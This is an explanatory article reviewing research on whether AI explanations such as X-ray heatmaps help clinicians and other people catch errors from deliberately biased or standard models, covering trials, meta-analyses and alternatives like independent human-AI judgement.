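Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings for the three diagnoses. The model was a standard one in three of those six cases and deliberately biased in the other three. A ninth case tested advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on most. The other 231 saw only the prediction.

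The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, and each clinician saw only one of them. One model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a BMI of 30 or more. Another always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and a third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. The standard model provided the ratings for the other two diagnoses.

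The heatmaps revealed these biases, at least to someone who knew what to look for. The "pneumonia" model had actually been trained to predict age, and its heatmap highlighted bones instead of the lungs. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), co-author Michael Sjoding says the heatmap for the biased heart failure model highlighted body fat.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how this changed.

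| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a slight harm. Even at the top of that interval, more than a third of the loss would remain. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

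### From a correct highlight to a caught error

A correct heatmap prevents an error only if the clinician notices which region it highlights, knows that this region is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discounts the prediction, and any of these steps can fail.

A clinician who is already weighing a patient's history, examination and laboratory results may barely look at the heatmap. One who does look may dismiss colour on the ribs as harmless imprecision. It is also hard to know which features are irrelevant. Pneumonia is common in very old people, so signs of age on an X-ray can seem plausible as evidence for it. With the COPD model, a heatmap can't single out the filter, because the filter covers the whole image.

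Discounting the model's rating may be the hardest step. A clinician who realises that the model has confused age with pneumonia still doesn't know what the patient has, and must make the diagnosis alone after seeing a confident rating.

These failures compound because all three steps must succeed. If each step succeeded 59% of the time, all three would succeed in about 20% of cases (0.59³), which is close to the share of the loss that heatmaps recovered in the trial (2.3 of 11.3 points). The 59% is hypothetical, but it illustrates how clinicians could be fairly good at every step and still miss most of the errors.

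A later experiment removed the need for all three steps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, hid wrong predictions about the same three diseases from some clinicians and told them that the model "defers to you". The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. To make the test more realistic, they also hid a few correct ones. The study covered 259 clinicians, and these are their treatment decisions for the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead them:

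| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. The gap in accuracy, 55% versus 62%, wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

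This result makes it less likely that better heatmaps alone would solve the problem. Even if a heatmap exposed every wrong prediction, clinicians would be in a similar position to those who got no prediction, and that group did not fully return to its usual performance.

### When the highlight itself is wrong

In the 2023 trial, the researchers built the biases themselves and the highlights pointed to those biases, so a more accurate importance method would not have helped people catch the errors. A wrong highlight causes a different failure by misleading people who read it carefully.

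Suppose a model relies on age but its heatmap highlights the lungs. A clinician who checks the heatmap will conclude that the model used the right part of the image and trust a bad prediction more. A heatmap can also give a careful reader a reason to reject a good prediction. In the X-ray experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it.

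*Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports an experiment with 136 people in which incorrect explanations affected how much participants relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a related danger, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026) tested the effect of persuasion in explanations written by language models. The measure was how many participants were more accurate than the AI that advised them, which requires overruling the AI on at least some of its mistakes. Of the 80 people shown only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is tentative.

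### Prediction alone as the control

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. In the 2023 trial, clinicians with the standard model and heatmaps did 4.4 points better than without AI. Clinicians who saw only the prediction gained 2.9 points, about two thirds as much, so the heatmaps can't be credited with the whole gain. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that without a group that saw only predictions, its researchers would have wrongly concluded from their data that explanations improved decisions.

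The largest synthesis so far keeps the two comparisons apart. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories with or without help. The effect size is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without) / standard deviation of people's accuracy.

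People given predictions with explanations were more accurate than people given no help, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). Compared with people given predictions alone, the SMD was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, these effects are 5.2 and 0.9 points. Assuming normally distributed scores, a random person given explanations as well as predictions would score higher than a random person given only predictions about 52.5% of the time.

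Even 0.09 may be too high. The weaker a study's design, the larger the benefit it tended to report:

| Studies comparing explanations with predictions alone | SMD |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, and its interval of −0.01 to 0.15 included zero. Feature importance explanations did slightly better than average, with an SMD of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). Counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the prediction, had no measurable benefit. But the differences between types of explanation weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for choosing one over another.

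Haag notes that an earlier synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found a similarly small effect of explanations compared with predictions alone, though it wasn't significant with only nine articles. Effects this small also explain why single experiments keep disagreeing, because a simple two-group experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09.

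### What average accuracy hides

Haag's outcome is overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = q · A(right) + (1 − q) · A(wrong),

where A(right) is how often the person decides correctly when the AI is right, and A(wrong) is how often they do so when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people who see only its predictions are correct in 90% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 72% + 8% = 80%. If explanations make the AI more convincing whether it is right or wrong, and the two figures become 95% and 25%, accuracy rises to 76% + 5% = 81%, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias when the adviser is a machine.

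Explanations can therefore produce an average gain while making people worse at catching errors. The 2023 trial is still unusually informative because it reported results for the biased model separately, and the harm appeared in those results.

### Dermatologists, fake reviews and faulty products

Explanations have improved accuracy in some experiments, including one with specialist doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The AI system had learned from explanations written by dermatologists, so it could name a familiar warning sign and mark where it was. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9% with the system's prediction alone and 82.7% with its explanation added. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013,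 effect size 0.29) and amounts to about one extra correct image for every two dermatologists.

Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the images rather than from the explanations, because every dermatologist saw the same images first with predictions and later with explanations. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, because radiologists are known to be poor at recognising images they have already read. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

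The gain may also have little to do with catching errors. In the eye-tracking data, which cover 753 diagnoses in each phase, dermatologists disagreed with the system 109 times when they saw only its prediction and 95 times when they also saw an explanation. The system scored 86.5% on its main test set, higher than the dermatologists scored with its help. Following it a little more often should therefore raise their accuracy, even if they missed just as many of its mistakes.

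In an earlier study by the same group, explanations brought no significant improvement over predictions alone. Chanda and colleagues point out that the earlier system was less accurate and showed all its explanations, including low-confidence ones, whereas the new system showed only those with the highest confidence. The dermatologists in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

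Explanations have also helped people detect deceptive texts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions on this task. Explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little information that people had not already used. This fits the fact that most readers can recognise a positive review without help, while unaided participants in a study of fake hotel reviews were right only 51.1% of the time (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026).

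Explanations also helped in a factory inspection task. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), untrained participants looked for defects in pictures of electronic products. When the AI explained its predictions, a larger share of the products they rejected were truly defective. They took about 4.5 seconds per picture with or without explanations. The AI found 92.9% of the defects on its own.

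In these three tasks, the AI was accurate and people working alone had room to improve. In the dermatology and inspection tasks, people could also check the explanation by looking for the scratch or irregular mole border it pointed to. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, adds that explanations help little when people can easily do the task alone. Together, these results suggest that explanations are more useful when the main problem is that people ignore good advice. In the hospital trial, the main problem was that clinicians followed bad advice, and interpreting the heatmaps required knowledge about the model that clinicians don't normally have.

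Other evidence from medical imaging is less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI's prediction (87.7%), and finally with a SmoothGrad importance map as well (88.5%). The last gain wasn't significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, although seeing the scans repeatedly should, if anything, have increased it. The study rated most rigorous in the review reported differences in understanding, trust and satisfaction, which don't show whether anyone made fewer mistakes.

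### Keeping the two judgements apart

People can't over-rely on an AI's answer if they decide before they see it. *Beyond AI advice* tested HCT, a method that combines independent human and AI judgements, against showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. Across 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, HCT was more accurate than 11 of the 16 kinds of explained advice. On the data from Chanda and colleagues' earlier study, explanations gave dermatologists no advantage over plain advice, but HCT raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

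HCT did worse on the fake hotel reviews. A separate human opinion is useful only if it is more accurate than a guess, and people's opinions of those reviews were only slightly more accurate than that.
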